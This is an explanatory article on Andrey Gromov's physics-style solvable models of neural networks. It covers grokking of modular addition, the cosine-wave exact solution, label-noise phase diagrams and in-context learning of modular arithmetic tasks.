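# Andrey Gromov's use of solvable models to understand neural networks

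## Gromov's stated approach and the problem it starts from

Andrey Gromov is a theoretical physicist who studies how neural networks learn. He works at Meta's Fundamental AI Research (FAIR) lab and is an adjunct assistant professor of physics at the University of Maryland. Using a method from physics, he looks for a network and a task small enough that a formula can describe what the network has learned, then checks the formula against a trained network. He has applied this method mainly to grokking, a sudden rise in a network's accuracy on unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples.

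Gromov began in condensed-matter physics, the study of how large numbers of particles behave together. He worked on the quantum Hall effect (the behaviour of electrons in a thin sheet under a strong magnetic field), on liquid crystals and on fractons, particle-like entities that can move only in restricted ways or not at all. According to Brown University's *Brown physics faculty member earns 2022 Sloan Fellowship* (2022), he joined the faculty there in 2019, after postdoctoral posts at Berkeley and Chicago, and studied materials whose large-scale properties depend on how the particles interact and hardly at all on what the particles are. By January 2023 he was at Maryland and Meta. His recent work includes much larger networks. In *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers*, Shigida, Hanin and Gromov (2026) look for a way to tune the training step size on a small model and reuse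 it on a big one.

Physicists call a model solvable when they can derive its behaviour as a formula, without simulating it. Few real systems allow this, so physicists leave out details until the mathematics becomes manageable. The standard example is the Ising model of magnetism, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbours, while heat disrupts the alignment. Zdeborová, in *Understanding deep learning is also a job for physicists*, notes that the model leaves out the quantum mechanics of magnetism and every detail of any particular material, yet explains why a magnet loses its magnetism when it gets hot. Physicists accept such large omissions only if the model still shows the effect they want to explain. The Ising model has no melting point, but it is useful for studying magnetism because it keeps the magnetic transition.

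A solvable model of grokking therefore has to exhibit grokking itself. In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) describes his set-up as "simple enough to be analytically tractable but complex enough to exhibit representation learning".

### The task and the network

The task is modular addition, which wraps around at a fixed number p as hours do on a clock. With p = 97, the sum of 96 and 3 is 2. There are only 97 × 97 = 9,409 pairs of numbers to add, so the experimenter can list every pair with its sum. PAIR, a research group at Google, calls modular addition "the fruit fly of grokking".

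Each number enters the network in one-hot form, as a list of 97 entries that are all 0 except for a 1 in that number's place. Two numbers make a list of 194 entries. The encoding distinguishes the numbers but carries no other information about them, so it doesn't show that 5 comes just before 6. Anything the network learns about the order of the numbers, or about the way they wrap around, must come from the examples.

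Gromov's network has two layers. The first multiplies the input by a table of weights, which gives one number for each of N hidden neurons, and each neuron then applies a nonlinear function to its number. In the solvable version that function is squaring. The second layer multiplies the results by another table of weights and produces 97 outputs, one for each possible answer, and the largest output counts as the network's answer. Up to a constant factor the whole network is

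f(x) = W⁽²⁾ (W⁽¹⁾x)²,

where x is the input list and W⁽¹⁾ and W⁽²⁾ are the two tables, with 3Np weights between them. Training starts from random weights. At each step an algorithm, in the plainest case gradient descent, measures the mismatch between the outputs and the right answers (the loss) and nudges every weight in the direction that reduces it.

The experimenter trains on only some of the pairs, the training set, and keeps the rest as a test set, because a network can do well on its training examples by storing them. With 500 hidden neurons, the network above would have 145,500 weights for at most 9,409 pairs. A network that fits its training set but fails on the test set has overfitted. A common remedy is weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, so that a weight stays large only if its size helps lower the loss. Methods of limiting overfitting, including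 weight decay, are called regularization.

### The puzzle of late generalization

Gromov took up a problem from *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), a paper by researchers at OpenAI. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on tables of operations such as modular addition, modular division and the composition of permutations. The transformer had two layers and about 400,000 weights. They gave it part of a table and had it fill in the blanks, a task they compared to solving a Sudoku.

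In their most striking run, the network trained on half the table for division modulo 97. It answered nearly all its training examples correctly in fewer than 1,000 steps. On the other half of the table it did no better than guessing, and it had barely improved after 100,000 steps. Its accuracy there then climbed to nearly perfect close to the millionth step.

Anyone watching that run at step 10,000 would have had good reason to stop it. Training accuracy was already at its maximum, and the loss on the unseen examples rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it came down. Power and colleagues remark that practitioners are used to small improvements after that loss stops falling, but in this run accuracy on the unseen examples jumped from chance to perfect.

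Within a certain range, a network trained on less data took far longer to generalize but ended up just as accurate, whereas less data normally lowers final accuracy. On the permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30% of the table used for training, removing one more percent of the data increased the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%. Weight decay helped more than anything else the group tried, more than halving the data needed compared with most other measures. The delay was typical only near the smallest amount of data that still allowed generalization. With plenty of data, accuracy on seen and unseen examples rose more or less together.

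By the start of 2023 there were several explanations of grokking, and they did not fit together well. In his survey of them, Gromov mentions Ziming Liu and colleagues, who saw a competition between two parts of the network, and Vimal Thilak and colleagues, who pointed to sudden explosions in the training loss under Adam, a popular training algorithm. Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum had reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that did modular addition, and they argued that grokking requires regularization. That claim seems to conflict with the most striking run by Power and colleagues, which used no weight decay. Gromov found the results inspiring but thought they left grokking "a somewhat mysterious effect".

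### How Gromov describes the approach

He also saw an opportunity in it. In the same paper he names six questions about deep learning that grokking makes it possible to study quantitatively, under controlled conditions:

1. What exactly does regularization do in deep nonlinear networks?
2. How do networks learn features, the patterns in the input that a neuron or layer comes to respond to?
3. How does the distribution of the training data affect the course of training and the accuracy on unseen data?
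4. How efficiently does training use data, parameters and computing power?
5. Can people interpret the features that a network has learned?
6. What can a given architecture express, and how complex is a given task?

The paper makes the most progress on the second and fifth, and leaves the sixth open. Any function of two numbers modulo p can be written as a p-by-p table, and there are p to the power p² such tables. Nearly all of them are random, with no rule a network could use to fill in missing entries. Addition is among the easiest to generalize. Functions like n³ + nm² + m fall somewhere between addition and the random tables, and neither Gromov's network nor the transformer could generalize them even when trained on more than 90% of the table. Gromov writes that it is unclear how to predict which functions an architecture will generalize.

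Gromov presented the work on 6 March 2023 in a twelve-minute talk, *A simple model for Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), at the American Physical Society's (APS) March Meeting in Las Vegas. In the abstract, he describes a network with a single hidden layer that groks under plain gradient descent with no regularization, and a formula for weights that gradient descent also finds, "thereby establishing complete interpretability of the algorithm learnt by the network". That claim applies to addition and closely related operations. The same network can also learn modular multiplication, for which Gromov had no formula.

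Also in 2023, he gave a talk titled "A solvable model for grokking modular arithmetic" at a workshop on neural scaling laws, whose theme was emergent behaviour and phase transitions in deep learning. "Solvable" is more exact than "simple", since very few small, simple networks have solutions that anyone can write down.

Gromov states his method most clearly in *To Grok or Not to Grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023), a paper he wrote with three colleagues at Maryland about training data with wrong answers mixed in. The paper starts from the practical difficulty of knowing whether a very large network "has memorized a particular set of examples or understood the underlying rule". Their approach is "motivated by theoretical physics". They choose models simple enough to analyse on paper, in which they already know what a neuron that follows the rule looks like and can pick out the neurons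 that merely memorize.

On 7 March 2024, Gromov gave an invited talk at the APS meeting in Minneapolis. In *Grokking and emergent capabilities in deep learning*, Gromov (2024) distinguishes two ways in which networks improve as they get more data and computing power. Some gains are smooth and follow predictable power laws, known as scaling laws. Others are sudden jumps on particular tasks, which he calls "both unpredictable and uncontrollable". He is describing performance curves and makes no claim here about danger or policy. He said the talk would use "a few simple models" of networks that learn simple mathematical operations to help explain the jumps.

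In that abstract, Gromov treats "emergent capabilities" and "grokking" as names for one effect, which is open to dispute. In the experiment on modular division, a single network trained on a fixed set of examples improved late in training. People usually use "emergent capabilities" to describe differences between separate models of different sizes. A solvable model of the late improvement may suggest a mechanism for the jump between sizes, but it cannot establish that the mechanism is the same.

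Gromov was interested in mapping the regimes of neural networks before he worked on grokking. In *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks using Partial Jacobians*, Doshi, He and Gromov (2021) asked which random starting weights let gradients, the signals that training sends back through the layers, cross a very deep network without dying out or blowing up. They calculated the boundary between the phase where gradients die out and the phase where they blow up for infinitely wide networks, and it closely matched their measurements on networks 50 layers deep and 500 neurons wide.

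### Other physicists of learning

Physicists have modelled learning machines since the 1980s. Zdeborová explains that the early models do not amount to a theory of deep learning because they assumed data without structure and had at most two layers, and because nobody had worked out in closed form what gradient-based training does to them. Gromov's model partly addresses these limits. Its data are structured by the rule of addition, but the network still has only two layers. The formula describes where gradient descent ends up but not how it gets there, though Gromov thought it plausible that some of the path could also be calculated.

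Roberts (2021), in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, calls on theoretical physicists to work on AI as physicists, by which he means tying theory directly to experiment. He argues that physics succeeds because its laws are sparse, meaning that a theory has far fewer parameters than there are experiments it can predict. A theory without that property would be a look-up table of results, much like a network that has memorized its training set. Gromov thanks Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin for detailed comments on the grokking manuscript, and Hanin is a co-author of the 2026 paper on step sizes.

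*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) shares this outlook. It proposes a "learning mechanics" and counts solvable models as the first of five signs that it is emerging. Many of the models it reviews are solvable because they are linearized in some way. Some remove the nonlinear functions from the network. Others treat the output as linear in the weights, so the features no longer change during training, which loses most of what makes networks interesting. Gromov's network is nonlinear in both respects, and Simon and colleagues list his 2023 paper as an attempt to go beyond linearization. They add that each such model captures only "a slice" of nonlinear learning and that no common framework joins them.

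In an interview with Imbue, an AI company that supported the proposal, Jamie Simon compares learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify circuits inside trained networks. Gromov's work on modular addition belongs to both fields. It explains what individual neurons do, as a biologist might, but does so with an equation.

Much of the physics of learning predicts a curve, such as the error for a given amount of data. Gromov's formula gives the weights themselves, and he compares them with the weights found by training. This comparison is needed because the formula alone proves only that some set of weights can perform addition, and gradient descent might find a quite different set. Zdeborová makes the general point that good parameters must exist and an efficient algorithm must be able to find them. Nanda and Lieberum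 had started with a trained network and worked out its algorithm. Gromov also derived weights from the mathematics of the task, so he could measure how far a trained network departs from the exact solution.

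## The exact solution for modular addition

Gromov's formula gives every weight in the network as a value on a cosine wave. With its constant factors restored, the network is

f(x) = W⁽²⁾(W⁽¹⁾x)² / (DN),

where D = 2p is the length of the input list. Dividing by the width N keeps the outputs finite however many hidden neurons the network has. The constants scale all the outputs equally, so they never change which one is largest, and the derivation below leaves them out.

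### Building addition from waves

Hidden neuron k has one weight for each value of the first number n, one for each value of the second number m, and one for each possible answer q. Gromov sets them to

- cos(2πkn/p + φ₁) for the first number,
- cos(2πkm/p + φ₂) for the second number,
- cos(2πkq/p + φ₃) for the answer.

The three waves in a neuron have the same frequency. Each completes k full cycles as its number runs through the p possible values, so the weights wrap around as modular arithmetic does. The phases φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ shift the waves by different amounts in different neurons.

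A one-hot input picks out one weight for each number, and the neuron adds the two. Write A for the angle 2πkn/p + φ₁ and B for 2πkm/p + φ₂. The neuron squares cos A + cos B, which gives

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B).

Before the squaring, each term depends on only one of the numbers, n or m. Squaring produces a term, cos(A + B), that depends on n + m.

The second layer multiplies all this by cos C, where C is 2πkq/p + φ₃, and adds up the results over the neurons. A product of two cosines splits into two waves, so the five terms become nine waves. The network needs just one of them:

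½ cos(A + B − C) = ½ cos(2πk(n + m − q)/p + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃).

Gromov requires φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃ in every neuron, which removes the phases from this wave. If q is the right answer, n + m − q is a multiple of p, so the cosine equals 1 in every neuron and the total is N/2. If q is wrong, the cosines of different frequencies cancel.

When p = 5, the sum 3 + 4 is 2 modulo 5. For the correct answer, q = 2, n + m − q is 5, so the cosines for k = 1 to 5 are all 1 and sum to 5. For q = 3, n + m − q is 4, and the cosines are 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309 and 1, which sum to 0. The cosines for the other three wrong answers also sum to 0.

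The other eight waves still contain phases. Gromov draws φ₁ and φ₂ at random, so each of these waves raises an output through some neurons and lowers it through others. Summed over N neurons, such a wave typically grows like √N, while the useful wave grows like N. The solution is therefore approximate and becomes more accurate as the network gets wider. With p = 97 and 500 neurons, about ten neurons share each of the 48 frequencies. The extra neurons add no new features, but they help the unwanted waves cancel.

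The cancellation needs separate phases for the two inputs. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which both numbers use the same weights, which forces φ₁ = φ₂. The phases then also drop out of two of the unwanted waves, and false peaks appear at the answers 2n and 2m. These are half as high as the true peak, so the network still answers correctly, but making it wider doesn't remove them.

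### Evidence that training finds these weights

Gromov trained networks with several optimizers and found periodic weights at the predicted frequencies. The values of φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered tightly around 0, and more tightly with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, than with plain gradient descent. Trained networks also reached perfect accuracy at smaller widths than networks built from the formula. Training can adjust each phase to improve the cancellation, while the formula relies on random phases.

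To follow the waves as they form, Gromov borrowed a measure from localization physics, the inverse participation ratio (IPR). Take a neuron's p weights for one of the input numbers and split them into frequencies with a Fourier transform. Scale the resulting components w̃ so that their squared sizes add up to 1, then sum the fourth powers:

IPR = Σ |w̃|⁴.

If the weights spread evenly over all p frequencies, each squared size is 1/p and the IPR is also 1/p, about 0.01 for p = 97. A pure cosine has two equal components in its complex Fourier transform, at k and p − k. Each has squared size ½, so the IPR is ½. Some papers give 1 for the exact solution, which is the result if the pair counts as one frequency. Gromov and his colleagues later used the IPR to find neurons that memorize.

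In a run with AdamW, the average IPR rose slowly from the start of training, while accuracy on unseen pairs was still poor. It rose faster during grokking, when test accuracy jumped, and kept rising after test accuracy reached 100%, before levelling off below the value for the exact solution. Gromov attributes the gap to noise left in the weights, which more data and longer training reduce.

### Does grokking need regularization?

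In Gromov's simplest experiment, the network trained on 49% of the addition table by gradient descent, with squared error as the loss and no regularization. It fitted the training pairs first. Its loss on unseen pairs peaked just before grokking, and then its accuracy on them rose sharply. The overall size of the weights began to grow at the same point.

Gromov's run shows that a network can grok without explicit regularization. This counts against Nanda and Lieberum's *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022), which Gromov read as saying that regularization is necessary. Their own summary was "Grokking = Phase Changes + Regularisation + Limited Data". They reasoned that memorizing takes more weight as the number of examples grows, while a general rule doesn't. Beyond some amount of data, the rule takes less weight than memorizing, and regularization then pushes the network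 towards it. They called this explanation speculative.

A possible reply is that the optimizer itself acts as a regularizer. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) notes that Thilak and colleagues suggested that the explosions in training loss they saw under Adam play this role. These explosions don't account for grokking under plain gradient descent.

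Regularization and adaptive optimizers still helped in Gromov's experiments, generally making grokking happen sooner and with less data. Power and colleagues had also found that regularization helped. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) derives two phases of training under weak weight decay of strength λ. The network quickly fits its training data, and then, after a time of order 1/λ, its weights slowly shrink. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) solves a linear model in which weight decay alone drives the late improvement, and the delay measured in modular addition scales as the model predicts. Neither mechanism can explain Gromov's unregularized run, where λ is zero and the weights grew.

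*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) proved that grokking can occur without weight decay, though in a much simpler classifier that doesn't do modular arithmetic. Its input contains one weak but perfectly reliable signal among many irrelevant numbers. The classifier quickly fits the training examples using the irrelevant numbers and only slowly learns to use the signal. Too much weight decay can keep it from reaching the target accuracy.

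The outcome can be different when the training data contains wrong answers. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, trained a two-layer network on 80% of the addition table and gave a tenth of those pairs random labels. Without weight decay, the network learned every training label, right or wrong, and scored 0 on unseen pairs. With a little weight decay, it still learned the training labels but scored almost 100% on unseen pairs. With five times as much, it didn't learn the wrong labels, and with ten times as much, it didn't learn at all. The result doesn't contradict Gromov's, because the network used a different loss and nonlinear function, but it suggests that grokking without regularization depends on the set-up.

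### Beyond addition

The derivation doesn't depend on the order of the input numbers, so the same steps give a network that computes f₁(n) + f₂(m) for any functions f₁ and f₂. The formula reaches 100% accuracy for n² + m². Relabelling the answers in the second layer also lets the network apply any invertible function F to the sum.

The formula reaches only about 51% accuracy on (n + m)² because squaring is not invertible. Modulo 97, both 3 and 94 have the square 9, but the formula can assign only one of them to the answer 9, so it is right for 49 of the 97 possible sums. A trained network's outputs showed both square roots, so training found a solution that the formula does not give.

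Results vary on tasks that mix products and sums. On n² + m² + nm, a network trained on 73% of the table scored about 97% on unseen pairs, but its loss on them stayed well above its training loss. Gromov concluded that it had not learned all the right features. On n³ + nm² + m, where the transformer had also failed, accuracy on unseen pairs never passed 1%, the rate expected from guessing among 97 answers.

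Gromov and three Maryland colleagues supplied the missing formula for multiplication in *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024). It uses the modular version of logarithms, which turn products into sums. Modulo 5, the first four powers of 2 are 2, 4, 3 and 1, so the logarithm of 3 is 3 and that of 4 is 2. These logarithms add modulo p − 1, which is 4 here, so 3 + 2 gives 1. The first power of 2 is 2, which matches 3 × 4 modulo 5. Zero has no logarithm and needs a separate neuron. The other weights are again cosines when the numbers are ordered by their logarithms. Networks trained on half the multiplication table for p = 97 showed the same hidden periodicity.

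The 2024 paper also covers sums of more than two numbers. To add S numbers, each neuron raises its input to the power S instead of squaring it. This produces many more unwanted waves, and the width needed to cancel them grows exponentially with S.

Gromov and his colleagues then combined these networks. One network computes each product in a polynomial, a sharpening step turns its output back into something close to a one-hot list, and an addition network sums the terms. The combined network can handle polynomials that standard networks fail to learn through ordinary training, so suitable weights for those polynomials do exist in a deeper network.

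They also proposed an answer to Gromov's earlier question about which tasks are learnable. They hypothesized that a two-layer network will generalize perfectly if the task has the form h(g₁(n) + g₂(m)), for any functions g₁, g₂ and h. Multiplication has this form, because logarithms turn products into sums, but n³ + nm² + m does not. Their experiments showed a clear difference between tasks with and without this form, but they had no proof.

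Gromov has also looked for learned algorithms outside arithmetic. In *Spectral Journey* (2025), Cohen, Gromov and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to find shortest paths in networks of up to ten points. The transformers' internal representation of a network correlated with the spectrum of its "line graph", a standard mathematical description of how its links connect. This led the researchers to a new approximate method, Spectral Line Navigation, which uses that spectrum to pick the next point greedily. The correlation is weaker evidence of what the transformers compute than the formula for the weights is for addition.

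### How complete is the interpretation?

Gromov's claim of "complete interpretability" holds up well for the network he studied. The formula accounts for the features, their frequencies and the relation between their phases, and leaves only some noise unexplained. The formula doesn't apply to every network that learns modular addition.

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on addition modulo 59 and found that the networks learned at least two algorithms. Both place the numbers around a circle. The "clock" algorithm adds the two angles, as one adds hours on a clock, which requires multiplying the inputs. The "pizza" algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers and finds which slice of the circle it lies in. It works poorly when the numbers are nearly opposite each other, because the midpoint then falls near the centre, where all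 the slices meet. Networks compensate by using several circles at once.

The algorithm a network learned depended on its width and on how much it used attention, which transformers use to combine information from different positions in the input. In one network without attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the outputs from each isolated circle, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. But by a strict test, only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles, and with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. Other networks used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of those networks for future study. Perfect accuracy on the same task is therefore poor evidence that two networks work the same way.

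The formula also doesn't explain why grokking happens. Gromov argues that at some point "the only way to decrease training loss is to start learning" the right features, an explanation he called "quite banal". His verbal argument doesn't predict when that point comes or show that the network couldn't keep improving its memorization.

Two later results make the explanation harder to defend in general. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained 20 networks on addition modulo 31 with an optimizer that takes steps of a fixed length. Over a stretch of 7,500 updates, accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90% in every run, while the training loss varied by less than 8%. They also proved that this can happen, but only for specially constructed starting weights. Their optimizer is unlike Gromov's, so his explanation may still be right for his own network.

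The other result concerns recursive feature machines, which are not neural networks. *Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar and colleagues, 2024) studied them on modular arithmetic. These machines predict an answer from how similar an input is to the stored examples. After each fit, they measure which directions in the input affect the predictions most and give those directions more weight in the next round. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan note that these machines grok at zero training loss. The improvement therefore can't come from a falling training loss.

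Gromov also linked grokking to feature learning more broadly, pointing out that models with fixed random features don't grok, at least on modular tasks. The recursive feature machines also learn features, which supports that link and suggests that the features matter more than neurons or gradient descent. Gning and Dohmatob's classifier is a counterexample outside modular arithmetic, because its useful feature is already in the input and the classifier only has to learn to rely on it.

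### What theorists have since derived about training

Gromov imposed the phase condition by hand. He and Wang's group, working with small starting weights and the complete addition table, showed how training produces it. In their network both inputs share a phase φ, so the condition becomes 2φ = φ₃. Let D be the mismatch 2φ − φ₃, and let α and β be the sizes of a neuron's input and output waves at one frequency. Early in training, to a good approximation,

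dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D and dβ/dt = pα² cos D,

while D itself moves towards 0. Better alignment makes the waves grow faster, and larger waves align faster. Each frequency evolves separately, so the frequencies within a neuron are in a race. The winner is the one that starts with a large wave and a small mismatch, which explains why a trained neuron ends up with a single frequency.

This analysis assumes that frequencies are the right way to describe the weights. Wang, Yao and colleagues derived this description from the training data. In a complete addition table, raising one number by 1 shifts every answer by 1. The statistics that drive early training therefore take the form of shifts, and cosine and sine waves are the patterns that keep their form under every shift. In this account, a neuron keeps a frequency only if that frequency grows faster than weight decay shrinks it.

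Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026), in *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*, took a more general approach, with diagrams like those physicists use for particle interactions. They obtained explicit formulas for how the loss changes during training in several simplified problems. One of the problems in their framework is closely related to modular addition, but their complete solution is for a simpler problem.

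These results confirm Gromov's guess that parts of the training process could be calculated. They don't yet explain his original experiment, in which the network saw about half the table and had no weight decay. A network that trains on the complete table has no unseen pairs, so it can't grok. He, Wang and colleagues propose an explanation for partial data, based on experiments with weight decay. The network first memorizes with a noisy mixture of frequencies. Weight decay then prunes the weaker frequencies while the strongest keeps growing, and test loss falls sharply. In the last stage, weight decay dominates and slowly brings accuracy on the unseen pairs close to 100%.

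## Phase diagrams for memorization, generalization and new tasks

A network that has learned the rule for addition may still be memorizing some of its training pairs. This is hard to detect when the training data are correct, because the rule and memorization give the same answers. Doshi and colleagues therefore gave some training pairs wrong answers. The rule never produces those answers, so a network that reproduces them must have memorized them.

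### Addition with wrong answers

They used Gromov's squaring network with p = 97 and 500 hidden neurons. They varied the data fraction α, the share of all 9,409 pairs used for training, and the corruption fraction ξ, the share of training pairs given random labels. They tested 17 values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and 19 values of ξ from 0 to 0.9, for 323 combinations, and repeated this grid at several strengths of weight decay.

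They then sorted the outcomes into phases and drew a phase diagram, like the charts that show the temperatures and pressures at which water is ice, liquid or vapour. Training accuracy here means agreement with the training labels, including the wrong ones, so a network that gives the true sum for a corrupted pair loses training accuracy.

| Phase | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Training accuracy | What the network does |
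|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | at least 90% | at least 90% | learns the rule and memorizes the wrong labels |
| Partial inversion | at least 90% | below 90%, but at least 100(1.05 − ξ)% | learns the rule and memorizes some wrong labels |
| Full inversion | at least 90% | below 100(1.05 − ξ)% | learns the rule and ignores the wrong labels |
| Memorization | below 90% | at least 90% | memorizes everything and guesses on unseen pairs |
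| Forgetting | below 90% | below 90% | learns the rule, then loses it |
| Confusion | below 90% | below 90% | never does well on either set |

"Inversion" means the network scores higher on unseen pairs than on its training labels. The figure is 1.05 rather than 1 to allow for lucky guesses and random variation.

The cut-offs affect the phase diagram. Partial inversion requires a training accuracy between 100(1.05 − ξ)% and 90%, which is possible only when ξ is above 0.15. At ξ = 0.05, a network that ignores every wrong label still matches about 95% of the training labels, which fits the definitions of both coexistence and full inversion.

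With α = 0.5 and ξ = 0.35, the network trains on about 4,700 pairs, roughly 1,650 of which have random labels. Without weight decay, it reaches nearly 100% on both the training labels and the unseen pairs, so it is in the coexistence phase. At a weight decay of 5, it still does well on unseen pairs but reproduces only some of the wrong labels. At 15, it scores 100% on unseen pairs and gives the true sum even for pairs it trained on with a wrong answer, so its training accuracy settles near 65%, the share of labels that are correct.

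The outputs for corrupted pairs change more gradually. At all three settings they have two peaks, one at the true sum and one at the wrong label. Without weight decay, the peak at the wrong label is higher, and the network reproduces nearly every wrong label even though it also computes the true sum. The two peaks are about level at a weight decay of 5, and the wrong one is very low at 15.

At a weight decay of 20, the network reaches full inversion, but then both accuracies fall to chance as its weights shrink towards zero. Doshi and colleagues offer a rough explanation. Near the rule-following solution, the gradients in a squaring network depend on a high power of the weights, so as the weights shrink, the gradients that could rebuild them shrink much faster. This forgetting occurred only with adaptive optimizers such as AdamW, and only in networks that had already grokked.

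Throughout the phase diagram, more data lets the network tolerate more wrong labels, and weight decay reduces the data it needs. The phase diagram for modular multiplication is almost identical. Other changes move the boundaries. With cross-entropy loss, which Wang and colleagues used in their label-noise experiment, inversion needs more regularization and occurs only in a narrow range of weight decay.

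### Which neurons memorize

In the coexistence phase, some neurons have a high IPR, meaning their weights are concentrated on a few frequencies, and others have a low IPR. Doshi and colleagues proposed that the high-IPR neurons follow the rule and the low-IPR neurons memorize. They tested this by pruning trained networks, removing neurons one at a time.

When they removed the neurons with the lowest IPR first, the network gradually stopped reproducing the wrong labels but stayed accurate on unseen pairs and on correctly labelled training pairs. When they removed those with the highest IPR first, accuracy on unseen pairs fell while the network kept reproducing the wrong labels. In networks with little or no weight decay, the low-IPR neurons also help to cancel the unwanted waves in the outputs. Removing them hardly affects accuracy, which depends only on the largest output, but it does affect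 the loss.

Strong weight decay leaves almost no low-IPR neurons. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, has a similar effect. In a network this wide, several neurons share each frequency, so losing a few neurons harms the rule less than it harms memorized answers.

BatchNorm works differently, by standardizing each neuron's output over a batch of examples and then multiplying it by a learned factor. At α = 0.65 and ξ = 0.2, the distribution of IPRs was much the same with and without BatchNorm, but the learned factors were larger for high-IPR neurons than for low-IPR ones, so the memorizing neurons remained but had less influence on the answer. In transformers and three-layer networks, BatchNorm produced only coexistence, and full inversion required weight decay.

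These results suggest that separate groups of neurons handle the rule and the exceptions. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found a less clear division. They trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113, mostly with ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, and then kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron. Even when 80% of the training labels were wrong, the filtered network scored almost perfectly on unseen pairs. Removing whole neurons by IPR helped much less, which suggests that many neurons carry part of the rule along with some of the memorized labels.

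In a network trained with 30% wrong labels, the filtered weights approximately satisfied Gromov's condition φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃. The filter turns every neuron's weights into cosines but doesn't set their phases, so this relation must have come from training.

Liu and Lu also found that networks fit wrong labels slightly sooner than correct ones at the start of training, contrary to the common view that networks learn typical examples first. Wang and colleagues attribute this to repeated labels. In a correct addition table, each first number appears with each answer exactly once. With random labels, some answers occur several times with the same first number, and the network can quickly learn to favour them.

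### New tasks from examples in the prompt

The networks in the label-noise study each learn a single task. Language models can also work out a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights, an ability known as in-context learning. The same four researchers studied it with modular arithmetic. He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, trained transformers on tasks of the form

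z = ax + by mod 29.

Each choice of a and b is a separate task, so there are 29 × 29 = 841 tasks. A prompt holds up to 32 examples from one task, each written as three numbers x, y and z. The transformer is not given a and b, and has to predict each z from the examples before it. The researchers kept some tasks and some pairs (x, y) out of training. They distinguished four phases by whether accuracy reached 75% on each kind of test. In all four, the transformer does well on the tasks and pairs it was trained on.

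| Phase | Seen task, new pairs | New task, seen pairs | New task, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution memorization | no | no | no |
| In-distribution generalization | yes | no | no |
| Out-of-distribution memorization | no | yes | no |
| Out-of-distribution generalization | yes | yes | yes |

The number of training tasks mattered most. Six-layer transformers could solve unseen tasks once they had trained on about 256 of the 841 tasks, but their accuracy on the training tasks fell at the same time. This happens, according to He and colleagues, because a transformer's storage is limited. It can memorize a small number of tasks and then only has to identify which one the prompt comes from, but when there are too many to store, it has to calculate the answer from the examples in the prompt.

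The ability to solve unseen tasks did not always last. In the six-layer transformer with 256 training tasks, accuracy on unseen tasks rose and then fell during training, probably because memorization eventually replaced generalization. With 512 tasks, the ability lasted. Four-layer transformers also lost it in some runs. The phase diagram for the six-layer model uses the best of three runs, with training stopped early, so it shows the transformers' best performance, which may differ from their performance at the end of training.

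For training, the researchers chose tasks in sets of four, such as (2, 5), (2, 7), (3, 5) and (3, 7), so that each value of a or b came up more than once. Every batch contained all the training tasks equally often and used the same sequences of x and y for each task. The researchers could not get the transformers to learn without these balanced batches. Ordinary text is not arranged this way, so the threshold of 256 tasks reflects favourable conditions.

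Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, trained six-layer transformers on the same family of tasks. They too found high accuracy on unseen tasks with 256 or more training tasks, if the pairs (x, y) had appeared in training. When the pairs were also new, the models succeeded only with the largest number of training tasks, and the result depended on the data fraction.

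They also compared the predictions of many slightly different versions of each trained network. The disagreement between versions dropped sharply as the transformer began to generalize. Measuring this disagreement doesn't require the correct answers, so it might help detect a new ability when those answers are unknown.

As in modular arithmetic, having many tasks shifts models from memorizing to generalizing in linear regression and in a task about drawing balls from urns, *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports.

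### Two algorithms for an unseen task

He and colleagues identified two methods that the transformers use on unseen tasks. In one, which they call ratio matching, the transformer scales the answer to an example in the prompt. Suppose a = b = 6, one of their test cases, and the prompt contains the example (2, 3) → 1, which is correct because 6 × 2 + 6 × 3 = 30, or 1 modulo 29. The pair (4, 6) is twice (2, 3), so the transformer can double the answer to get 2. This works only if the new pair is a multiple of one in the prompt. A single example covers 29 of the 841 pairs, and ten examples with different ratios cover 281.

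Modular regression also adds examples together. If the prompt also contains (1, 0) → 6, the transformer can answer (5, 6), which is not a multiple of either example. Doubling (2, 3) and adding (1, 0) gives (5, 6), so the answer is 2 × 1 + 6 = 8. As long as neither example is a multiple of the other, two examples are enough for the transformer to answer every possible pair without working out a and b.

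With very few examples, both the two-layer and the four-layer transformers used ratio matching. With about ten examples, the four-layer transformer switched to modular regression and answered almost perfectly, while the two-layer one kept using ratio matching and missed many pairs. The researchers found this by comparing the transformers' answers on all 841 pairs with those ratio matching could supply.

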